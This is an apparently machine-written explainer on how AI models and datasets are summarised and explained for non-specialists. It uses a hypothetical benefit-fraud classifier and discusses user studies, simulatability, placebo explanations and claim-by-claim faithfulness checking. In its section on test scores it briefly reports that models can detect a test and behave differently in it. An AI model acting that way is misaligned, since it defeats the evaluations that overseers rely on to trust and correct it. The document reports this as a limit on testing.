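# Summaries of AI models and datasets for people who are not specialists

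## Models, datasets and the people who need a summary of them

A summary of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or dataset is a short account that someone reads in place of the full evidence. It may be text, numbers, a few examples or a chart. Its readers have to act on a system they cannot examine themselves. They include programmers building on another company's model, managers choosing a supplier, regulators, and people whose applications a computer has turned down. A non-specialist here is anyone who must act on a summary without training in machine-learning analysis, which includes many professional software developers and testers.

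### Basic terms

A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, such as a prediction, a label or a passage of text. Most current models learn from examples rather than follow rules written by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers set up a network of simple processing units in layers, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units when the output is wrong. This repeated adjustment is called training. The connection strengths are called weights, and they are among the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A trained model is the program together with its learned parameters.

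A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences, patient records or past benefit claims. Developers train a model on some examples and keep others back to test it. People also select, clean and often label the examples, so a dataset reflects many human choices.

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". A large language model learns from large amounts of text and performs many language tasks, including translating, summarising and answering questions. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are tests with fixed tasks and a fixed way of scoring the results.

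Specialists also distinguish between a model and a system, which is the finished product built around one or more models, including its screens, filters and connections to other software. Most users don't make this distinction. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, who spoke of the algorithm, its explanations and even the "contact us" button as one thing. A summary that covers only the model can therefore mislead readers who assume it covers the whole product.

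### Why the parameters and the outputs are not enough

Anyone with access to a model's files can print out its parameters, which are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore have no guide to what the numbers mean either.

An obvious next step is to pick out one unit of the network, a "neuron", and see what activates it. This works well when the neuron stands for one thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active whenever the word "blue" appears and that, when a researcher manipulates it, pushes the output towards or away from blue-related ideas. Many neurons, though, respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, and a network may also represent information for which people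 have no word. Specialists have methods that reveal more, but these take a great deal of time and computing power, often give an incomplete account, and require access to the model's internals that an outside buyer may not have.

Nobody can read all the outputs of a language model, because people can type anything into it. An auditor could read every decision that a classifier with a narrow task made last year, but would still have to find the pattern in those decisions, and they cover only the cases that happened to come up. Two models can agree on every case tried so far even though one uses features that hold up elsewhere and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test data.

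Test scores have further weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that test questions can leak into the training data, that every good model may score near the maximum on a benchmark, and that models can detect a test and behave differently in it. If a developer updates a model after testing, the results describe an earlier version. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the frequent mismatch between a system's performance in tests and in real use.

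### What a summary can describe

Suppose a government agency that pays benefits is considering a classifier to catch fraudulent claims. The classifier reads each claim (income, employment history, household, changes of address) and either passes it for payment or refers it to an investigator. The supplier trained it on old claims that investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent. This model is hypothetical, but governments have used automated systems to detect welfare fraud. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind one called SyRI was unlawful because it did not comply with the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, caution that the ruling concerns the circumstances of that case and settles little about automated fraud detection in general,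 though it confirms the importance of transparency when a system uses personal data.

A summary of the hypothetical classifier could explain a single prediction, such as why it referred a particular claim. It could describe the classifier's general behaviour, such as which kinds of claim it raises false alarms on. Or it could describe the dataset, including which years, regions and types of claimant the old claims cover, and who decided that a claim was fraudulent. Each is a poor substitute for the others. A correct account of one referral doesn't show whether the model treats seasonal workers badly as a group, and a good record across all claims doesn't help a claimant whose claim was misclassified.

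Summaries also differ in whether they state what a model does or why. For example, a summary might state that the classifier refers claims with gaps in the employment history more often than similar claims without gaps. Anyone who can run the model can check this by feeding in pairs of similar claims with and without gaps. An explanation of why the model does this describes the computation inside it, and checking it means altering that computation and observing whether the behaviour changes as expected.

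Much of what the industry calls explanation lies between the two. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. It can show that the employment gap counted heavily towards a referral, but it does not show how the model represented the gap or combined it with the other inputs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the contrast between behaviour and mechanism is misleading at best, because researchers normally look for a mechanism to explain a behaviour, and they test a proposed mechanism by intervening on the model and watching what it then does. That is a fair description of the research, but the distinction still matters to someone reading a summary. A claim about why a model does something needs more evidence than a claim about what it does, and the two can look equally confident.

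### Four readers of one fraud model

To decide what to change, the developer of the fraud classifier needs to know which kinds of claim the model gets wrong and whether the training data is at fault, for example because one office recorded employment dates differently from the rest. The developer can then collect better examples, retrain the model or change the point at which it refers a claim. An overall score is of little help with these decisions.

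A tester needs a clear statement of what the model is supposed to do and some indication of where it is likely to fail. The tester can then decide which claims to test next and whether the problems already found are serious enough to delay the release.

The manager who decides whether to buy the model has more to consider and usually less time. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes business owners as wanting to know whether a model meets users' expectations, complies with regulation and delivers value. This manager would want to know whether the supplier tested the model on claims like the agency's own, how much work false alarms would create for investigators, and whether the agency could defend the system in court. The manager can buy, refuse, or buy on conditions such as a trial period.

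The claimant did not choose the model and may learn of it only when a payment stops. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses a similar hypothetical case, in which a system ranks candidates for welfare support. It holds that applicants must be able to understand the main reasons for an adverse decision and correct errors with evidence, and that the agency should not place too much of the burden of correcting errors on them. If an employer reported late, an explanation may accurately cite a gap in employment as the model's reason even though the gap never existed. The claimant therefore needs to see both the recorded fact and its weight in the result to decide whether to accept the decision, send in a correction or appeal.

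Mansi and colleagues distinguish between a system's output, the decision a person makes with it, and the outcome that follows. In the benefit case, the referral is the output, an official's choice to suspend payment is the decision, and unpaid rent might be the outcome. They used their interviews to compile a catalogue linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Many of these were practical, such as telephoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher, while others were purely mental. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, could name only trusting the application more. The participants were responding to an imagined scenario and a mock-up screen, so the catalogue records what they said they would do.

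### Describing readers by knowledge and goals

Sorting readers by job, as in the fraud example, is common. In *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations*, Giabbanelli and Agrawal (2025) group readers in a similar way for a simulation of a hospital's layout. Administrators want to know about throughput and staffing, clinicians about delays between departments, patients about finding their way, and public health officials about emergencies. Giabbanelli and Agrawal propose a procedure for finding out what each group needs and having language models write explanations to meet those needs, but they had not yet tested it with readers.

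Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (*Beyond Expertise and Roles*, 2021) argue that job titles are too coarse. A category such as "model consumer" can include both a doctor and the doctor's patient. They also criticize the scale from novice to expert, because it treats all novices as alike and ignores what people know from experience. They propose describing a reader's knowledge separately from the reader's needs.

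Their framework divides knowledge into three kinds. Formal knowledge is the theory found in textbooks, instrumental knowledge is skill in applying theory with tools, and personal knowledge comes from a person's own life and culture. Each kind can be about machine learning, about the subject of the data, or about the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the model. For the fraud classifier, the framework might give the following combinations.

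| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Practice with ready-made modelling tools | Tricks learned from building earlier models |
| Benefits | Benefit law | Practice with the agency's case files | Having lived on benefits |
| Milieu | Research on poverty and discrimination | Everyday use of other automated systems | A community's past dealings with officials |

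A claimant with no knowledge of machine learning may understand better than the developer that seasonal work leaves harmless gaps in an employment record. The claimant could therefore help correct the model, which a label such as "lay user" tends to obscure.

Suresh and colleagues sort people's needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The second has seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, working out how to act on its output, justifying an action based on that output, learning how one's own data is used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. These objectives depend on smaller tasks, and one task can serve several objectives. For instance, judging how reliable a single prediction is helps an official decide whether to act on a referral, and helps a claimant show that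 the official should not have acted on it.

The authors then used this scheme to classify 58 papers on interpretability. The objectives of improving a model and justifying a decision each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and learning how one's data is used in six. Papers on the last two objectives mostly made the legal case for them without building anything to meet them. This imbalance affects what an explanation contains. A rejected loan applicant who is told that a higher income would have secured the loan is left to earn more, whereas evidence that the model discriminates would give the applicant grounds to challenge the decision.

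The scheme fits the coded literature reasonably well, although it leaves out a few needs, such as a company's wish to persuade its users. The coding does not show that summaries designed with the scheme work better for anyone. Suresh and colleagues themselves call the scheme's value for comparing user studies speculative.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI (tools that produce content such as text and images), 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Among end-users, 28% said that current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

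End-users, builders and policymakers all put accuracy and privacy at the top, and all rated the survey's 13 transparency features as important, including source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits. On a 100-point scale, end-users rated the features' importance about 35 points higher than their availability, a much larger gap than among builders. Only 32% of end-users knew of model cards, which are documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. Awareness of system cards, the longer reports that AI companies publish with major models, followed the same pattern.

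The survey also gives some support to the view that people's needs depend on more than their job titles. For a chatbot's answer to a harmless factual question, all three groups most often chose sources, an explanation and a statement of confidence. Among end-users, the share choosing a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% for that question to 44% for one about a persistent headache. Builders selected features such as audits and published evaluations more often when they had to choose between models. For builders, the stakes and the task changed together, so the survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

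The way Smith and colleagues recruited respondents limits what can be concluded from their percentages. They recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks. End-users came mainly from Prolific and policymakers mainly from the networks. The main text lists Prolific as the main source of builders, but an appendix lists the networks. More than two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, and all had to speak English. None of the three groups is a random sample of its population, and some of the differences between groups may come from how the team recruited them. Even a random sample of 56 policymakers would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the four-point gap between builders and policymakers is not evidence of a real difference.

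The availability figures also reflect respondents' impressions. A person who answered "no" may have had the feature and never found it. Many respondents did not know whether a feature was available (121 in the case of independent audits), and the figures exclude those answers. The survey did not test whether anyone understood a model card or made a better decision after reading one. It also concerned people who use, build or regulate generative AI, and a claimant whom a fraud classifier has referred to an investigator may not belong to any of those groups.

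## What it means to understand a model, and how understanding is measured

The survey by Smith and colleagues recorded what people wanted to know about AI systems. Testing whether they understand the answers requires a different kind of study, in which people answer questions with right and wrong answers or make decisions that can be checked. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this, and Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the field still has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Studies use the word "understanding" for several different things, and a reader can have one without the others.

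### What a study can measure

Suppose the supplier of the fraud classifier gives a benefits official this summary: "The model refers most claims with an employment gap of more than three months. It often refers seasonal workers by mistake, because their gaps are usually harmless." A researcher could ask the official any of the following questions.

| Measure | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the model chooses claims? |
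| Recall | According to the summary, whose claims does the model often refer by mistake? |
| Simulatability (forward) | Here is a new claim with a five-month gap. Will the model refer it? |
| Simulatability (counterfactual) | The model referred this claim, which has a five-month gap. Would it have done so if the gap had been one month? |
| Trust | From 1 to 7, how much do you trust the model to choose claims for investigation? |
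| Reliance | You were inclined to pay this claim, but the model has referred it. What do you do now? |
| Decision quality | Is this claim fraudulent? (The researcher compares the answer with the result of a full investigation.) |

Perceived understanding is the reader's own estimate of how well they understand the model, and recall shows only that they took in the words of the summary. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output or errors on cases they have not seen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the reader sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

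Trust is a person's attitude toward a model, while reliance is their behaviour in following its advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Decision quality is whether the person's final decision is correct, whatever they think of the model. To measure it, a researcher needs cases with known answers, such as claims that investigators have already settled.

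These measures can give different results. An official might repeat the summary word for word and still not know how the model will treat a claim from someone who took four months of unpaid parental leave, because the summary leaves open whether such leave counts as a gap.

A person can also be good at forward simulation and bad at counterfactual simulation. In an office where almost everyone with a long gap is a farm worker, an official who believes that the model singles out farm workers would predict most of its referrals correctly. But the official would probably be wrong about what the model would do with a farm worker's claim that had no gap. A claimant who wants to know which entry in the record to correct needs the second kind of prediction.

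Correctly predicting what a model will do does not guarantee good decisions either. An official may know that the model will refer a fruit picker with a winter gap, and still suspend the payment because they assume the referral points to a real problem. Conversely, an official who follows an accurate model on every claim will make mostly good decisions without understanding the model, but will go wrong on the kinds of claim it handles badly.

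### Four premises behind giving people summaries

The usual argument for summaries is that people who read them will understand the model and therefore decide better. It depends on four premises:

1. The summary is true of the model or dataset.
2. The reader grasps it.
3. The reader's judgement changes in the right cases.
4. The reader is able to act on that judgement.

If the summary is false, careful readers may do more harm than careless ones. For example, the fraud classifier might actually handle seasonal workers well and make its mistakes on people who have recently moved house. An official who studied the summary and applied it would then pay fraudulent claims from seasonal workers and suspend payments to honest people who had moved.

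Readers can also misunderstand a true summary. An official might read that the model often refers seasonal workers by mistake and conclude that seasonal workers often commit fraud.

The third premise holds only if the official becomes more doubtful about referrals of seasonal workers but not about other referrals. An official who loses confidence in the whole model after reading the summary, and starts overruling referrals at random, has understood something true about the model but may make worse decisions than before.

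Finally, the official may spot a mistaken referral but be unable to stop it, because the software suspends payments automatically. A claimant may spot the false entry in the record only after the deadline for appeals has passed.

A false or misunderstood summary sometimes leads to a good decision, but only by luck. Another defence of summaries is that claimants have a right to know the reasons for a decision about them, whether or not knowing improves anything. This defence doesn't need the last two premises, but it still requires the summary to be true and the claimant to understand it.

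Ratings of understanding or trust do not directly test any of the four premises. Recall and simulation questions test whether readers understand a summary, and decision tasks test whether their judgement changes in the right cases. Whether readers can act on that judgement depends on their workplace's rules and software, which experiments usually leave out.

### Data scientists reading charts

Even people with technical training often fail to understand an explanation of a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who build and analyse models for a living. They trained models on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave each participant charts from one of two widely used tools. One tool, SHAP, calculates feature attributions for models that are too complex to read directly. The other displays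 a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate score for each input, so a chart can show everything an input contributes.

Researchers planted typical faults in a dataset and asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to explore it. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as software might do to fill in missing values. The charts therefore showed a sharp jump in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. One of the others commented: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

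The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and asked what the scores on the charts represented. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score accurately and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half did not understand the chart at all, and they often mistook the score for the model's prediction. For charts of overall importance, only 1.9% described the score accurately.

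The researchers showed about half of the respondents charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, so many had evidently noticed something odd. But they did not rate the model as significantly less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents rated it on the "ready" side of the scale.

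Asking people to define a score is a strict test, and some who failed it may still have got useful information from the chart. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate general understanding of the charts from understanding of the scores. Self-ratings also had some value, since respondents who were more confident in their understanding tended to answer more multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Respondents who read the charts more accurately tended to be more cautious about deploying the model.

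The participants had machine learning experience and a tutorial to consult, so a benefits official would probably not do better with the same charts. Making an explanation easier to read may not be enough to prevent misreadings. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews later work on the problem, including a finding that people can draw false conclusions from explanations that are very easy to understand. It attributes part of the problem to explanations that leave out information readers need to interpret them correctly.

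### Testing whether people can predict a model

Simulation tests are hard to design well. If readers see an explanation of the same case they have to predict, the explanation may reveal the model's output. If the model is usually right, readers can score well by working out the correct answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid both problems. In their forward test, they explained some cases and tested people on others. They also chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and tested the same people before and after they saw explanations.

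The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One set of models labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted income from the same kind of census data that Kaur and colleagues used. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered inputs, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them.

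Hase and Bansal compared five methods of explanation and found only two clear improvements. The first was with LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around a single case with a simple formula and shows the weight of each input. On the census data, it raised readers' accuracy by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), from an average of about 71% without explanations. The other method shows readers a known case that the model treats as similar. It raised their accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points (interval about 1 to 18).

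These results are weak. The paper reports 20 such estimates, and chance alone would, on average, make one of them look significant at the usual 5% level. Hase and Bansal also point out that the experiment was small enough that it could have missed real benefits from the other methods.

One of their examples shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. A model had labelled a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the explanation was that a sentence containing the word "bittersweet" will very probably be labelled positive. Participants then had to predict the label for an altered sentence in which, among other changes, "teary" had replaced "bittersweet". The rule applies only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not help them. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct after explanations. Similarly, a fraud claimant who learns that a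 long gap is enough to trigger a referral still does not know whether removing the gap would prevent one.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated, but it raised accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The ratings may therefore be only a weak guide to how useful an explanation is, or no guide at all.

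Simulation tests are now common in research on language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design to test language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and language models as readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare two kinds of written explanation. In part of *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models took the place of human readers. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker readers make predictions but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Tests with language models as readers are cheap and can cover far more cases than an experiment with students, but a benefits official may read an explanation quite differently from a language model.

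### Predicting a model well and using it badly

The clearest evidence that prediction and good judgement are separate comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest version of the model used this formula:

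Predicted price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula gives a price of $878,000 for a 788-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom, and $1,516,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone with the formula can work out both figures exactly. But a person has to notice the unusual combination of three bathrooms and only one bedroom to see that the second price is far too high, because the model does not take that combination into account.

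The first experiment had five groups. Four saw a model that used either two or eight inputs, with or without its formula, and the fifth had no model. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same prediction after rounding, so any differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model. Participants first practised on ten apartments with the true prices revealed. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

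People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output more accurately than any other group. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its formula. They would have made better estimates by following it more closely. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but worse ones than the model itself.

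For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. For the other unusual apartment, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction, but those who saw it gave estimates further from the real sale price.

The team then ran three more experiments to find out why.

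| Experiment | Participants | Design | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting large errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they learned of the model | No significant difference |
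| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that an apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The pattern suggests that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself. Participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment on its own, and in the fourth the warning drew their attention to the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also considered whether people who had just worked out the model's high figure became attached to it. Attachment cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the fourth experiment didn't guess the model's output, and the harm still appeared when there was no warning.

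In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale) in the model's predictions than people who saw the eight-input model without a formula, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

In terms of the four premises, the summary was true, since it was the model's actual formula, and readers understood it well enough to predict the model's output. But their judgement did not change in the right cases. The experiments tested one simple model on one task, and participants received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. The experiments do not show that hiding a formula is generally wise. The researchers themselves used the formula to find apartments that the model would overprice, as a tester with enough time would.

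### Placebo explanations and satisfaction ratings

A placebo explanation is text that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. It serves the same purpose in experiments on AI as a pill with no active ingredient does in a drug trial, where taking any pill can make people feel better. If people who receive the placebo explanation report more satisfaction than people who receive nothing, the presence of text has an effect. The content has an effect if people who receive a real explanation do better than the placebo group. Researchers cannot separate these effects if they compare only a real explanation with none.

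Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested all three conditions with 189 people, 63 in each group. Participants had to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. They practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answers, while another also read placebo text such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which only repeats the answer. The third group was also given the reason, for example that a person with a long life expectancy should file late to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

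The average error per choice was 2.52 years with real explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebos. The difference between real explanations and placebos was statistically significant. Compared with no explanation, real explanations significantly increased the bonus money participants earned for accuracy, but did not significantly reduce the error in years. Yet participants who read placebos were as satisfied with the AI assistant as those who read real explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

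Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them, but the ratings were not enough to establish either that the placebo and real explanations differed or that they were equivalent. People who did better on the test gave higher ratings. They had already seen their errors and earnings when they filled in the survey, so they may have been rating their own success. The experiment also taught people how a pension calculator works, which is simpler than how a trained model behaves.

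An earlier experiment by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), found a similar result with chess puzzles. Real explanations led to higher scores than placebos did, but satisfaction did not differ significantly. In one of the other studies that Shymanski and colleagues review, placebo explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another, which used highlighted areas of images, people responded differently to meaningful and meaningless explanations. Researchers therefore cannot assume that readers will tell real explanations from placebos, although they sometimes do.

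This affects how much weight to give studies that rely on ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding explanations to charts raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people, but the comparison doesn't show whether the content of the explanations caused the increase. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used language models in place of readers and included a placebo. They attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text.

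Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people will put up with an explanation and read it to the end. Perceived understanding also matters because people who feel they understand a model may stop asking questions. An easy improvement is to test people before asking them to rate themselves. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated their own understanding lower after a test.

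### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most research on AI explanations doesn't test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of Scopus, a large research database, done with a librarian's help. The search found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 253 had titles or abstracts containing terms that suggested human testing. The team read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had carried out some kind of human study, or 0.7% of all the papers in the search.

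A keyword search can miss papers. This one looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would not have come up. Suh and colleagues say that even if the true number were ten times higher, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people.

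Other counts suggest that the search missed many user studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 that met its strict criteria in healthcare alone. Before narrowing to healthcare, the review had 1,346 papers whose titles and abstracts suggested a user study of explanations. That figure is too high as a count of real studies, since 84 of the 274 healthcare papers then examined had no user study. It equals about 7% of the 18,254 papers, although the two searches covered different sources.

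Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated its method with users. The share therefore depends heavily on which papers one counts, and 0.7% is best treated as a lower limit. Some papers do not need a user study, for instance when scientists use an explanation method to make a discovery that other experts can check directly. Even so, in all these counts, most papers proposing explanations do not test them on people.

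The existing human studies vary in quality. Among the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation containing grammatical errors.

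## Whether a short description is true to the model

Researchers have to compare a summary with the model itself to find out whether the summary is true, because user studies test only what people do with it.

### Faithful, specific and readable

Faithfulness is how accurately a summary describes the model. Specificity is how well it distinguishes that model from others. Neither has much to do with readability, which is how easily people can follow the text.

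"The model is right about most claims but can make mistakes on unusual ones" is easy to read and probably true of the fraud classifier, but it is probably also true of rival products, so it doesn't help a manager choose between two suppliers. "The model refers every claim filed on a Tuesday" is just as readable and more specific, but false. A printout of the model's parameters is accurate and specific, but people can't understand the model by reading it.

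Vague text is hard to prove wrong, so a writer can avoid false statements by avoiding definite ones. A test of faithfulness alone therefore favours vague summaries.

### Two true summaries of one model

Suppose the benefits agency tries the classifier on 10,000 settled claims, of which 200 were fraudulent. It refers 500 claims, 160 of them fraudulent and 340 honest. Seasonal workers filed 170 of the 340 honest claims it refers, but only 490 of the 9,800 honest claims overall. The supplier and a claimants' charity each write a summary of these results.

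- **Supplier:** "The model catches four out of five fraudulent claims. It passes more than 96% of honest claims without delay."
- **Charity:** "More than two-thirds of the claims that the model refers are honest. It refers about one in three honest claims from seasonal workers, and it still misses a fifth of all fraud."

Every sentence in both descriptions is true, but a manager who read only the supplier's version might buy the model, and one who read only the charity's might refuse it. Checking each sentence separately would not reveal that the supplier left out the seasonal workers, that the charity left out how few honest claims the model refers overall, or that readers of the supplier's version are likely to think most referrals are correct.

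### Checking a summary claim by claim

Checking statements one at a time is still the obvious place to start. Zheng, Lapata and Pan describe the usual method in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025). A program, often a language model, splits a text into small statements, compares each one with the source material, and combines the verdicts into a score. When the text is a summary of a model, the source material is the model's past outputs or the results of new tests.

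The two-sentence summary that the benefits official read in the previous section contains four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model refers most claims with a gap of more than three months | Count its referrals among such claims |
| It often refers seasonal workers by mistake | Compare its false alarms for seasonal workers with those for other people |
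| Seasonal workers' gaps are usually harmless | Look at settled cases (this claim is about people, not the model) |
| The gaps cause the mistakes | Remove the gaps from the records and run the model again |

Splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one exposes a false clause inside a mostly true sentence and shows the writer what to correct. It catches invented facts and wrong numbers. It also forces someone to define words such as "often", which nobody can check otherwise.

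The method is weak where the meaning depends on how statements relate to each other. Zheng and colleagues showed this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell them in the new order. In one original summary, Mike's violence comes before his break-up with Amy and her outing with John. In the misleading version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence, though every event did happen.

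The claim checker FactScore scored 50.45 at telling the accurate texts from the misleading ones, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The same language model scored only 64.23 when it judged each text as a whole. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events, and it beat the other claim checkers by over 8%. Summaries of models are seldom stories, but they can mislead in the same way. Readers of "The agency installed the model in March. Fraud losses fell in April" could infer that the model caused the fall, although neither sentence includes that claim.

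Claim checking starts from what the writer included, so it also misses omissions. The supplier's summary would pass, and so would the single sentence "The model reads claims." A company could also pass while publishing only its favourable results. Some automatic methods make omissions likely by design. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a method in which one language model studies another and writes an overall report based on the tasks with surprising results. Such a report could be accurate and still leave out the ordinary behaviour that users will mostly see.

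To find omissions, a checker needs an independent list of what the summary should contain. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, point out that nobody can measure how complete a list of a model's weaknesses is without already knowing the weaknesses. They therefore invented test results for an imaginary model with ten weaknesses they chose, and tested how well different methods recovered them.

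### How PRESS writes a Report Card

Another approach tests the whole summary by giving it to a reader with a task to do. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) did this with an early kind of automatic summary, in which one language model describes another's ability in a single subject. Each of these report cards has about ten headings with a few sentences under each. According to the card for Llama 3 70B in high-school physics, the model has a solid understanding of Newton's laws but makes mistakes when identifying pairs of action and reaction forces.

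Yang and colleagues call their procedure PRESS, short for Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect the model's answers to 40 questions on the subject.
2. The writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a batch of eight answers and drafts a card.
3. The writer reads another batch of eight and drafts new notes on those answers.
4. If the card and the notes together would be too long, the writer merges them into one text. Otherwise, it adds the notes to the card.
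5. The writer repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has completed five rounds.

The settings limit a card to 768 words and 12 headings. Yang and colleagues worked through the answers in batches because a writer that read them all at once tended to make general remarks and miss finer details.

Forty answers spread over the card's ten headings average four per heading, so a phrase such as "struggles with combinatorial concepts" may rest on one or two mistakes. Merging can also drop a rare but serious fault that appeared in only one batch.

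### Matching cards to answers

To measure specificity, Yang and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, two cards and two sets of answers to the same three questions. This "guesser" had to match each card to the answers written by the model it described. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test covered nine models, with 8,640 trials per subject.

The researchers compared the cards with two alternatives. In the first, the guesser saw a few of each model's earlier answers (usually four) instead of a card. In the second, a fixed rule replaced the guesser. It matched the higher-scoring set of answers on the three-question quiz to the model with the higher overall score in the subject, choosing at random in a tie.

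| Subject | Cards | Knowing the stronger model | Raw examples |
|---|---|---|---|
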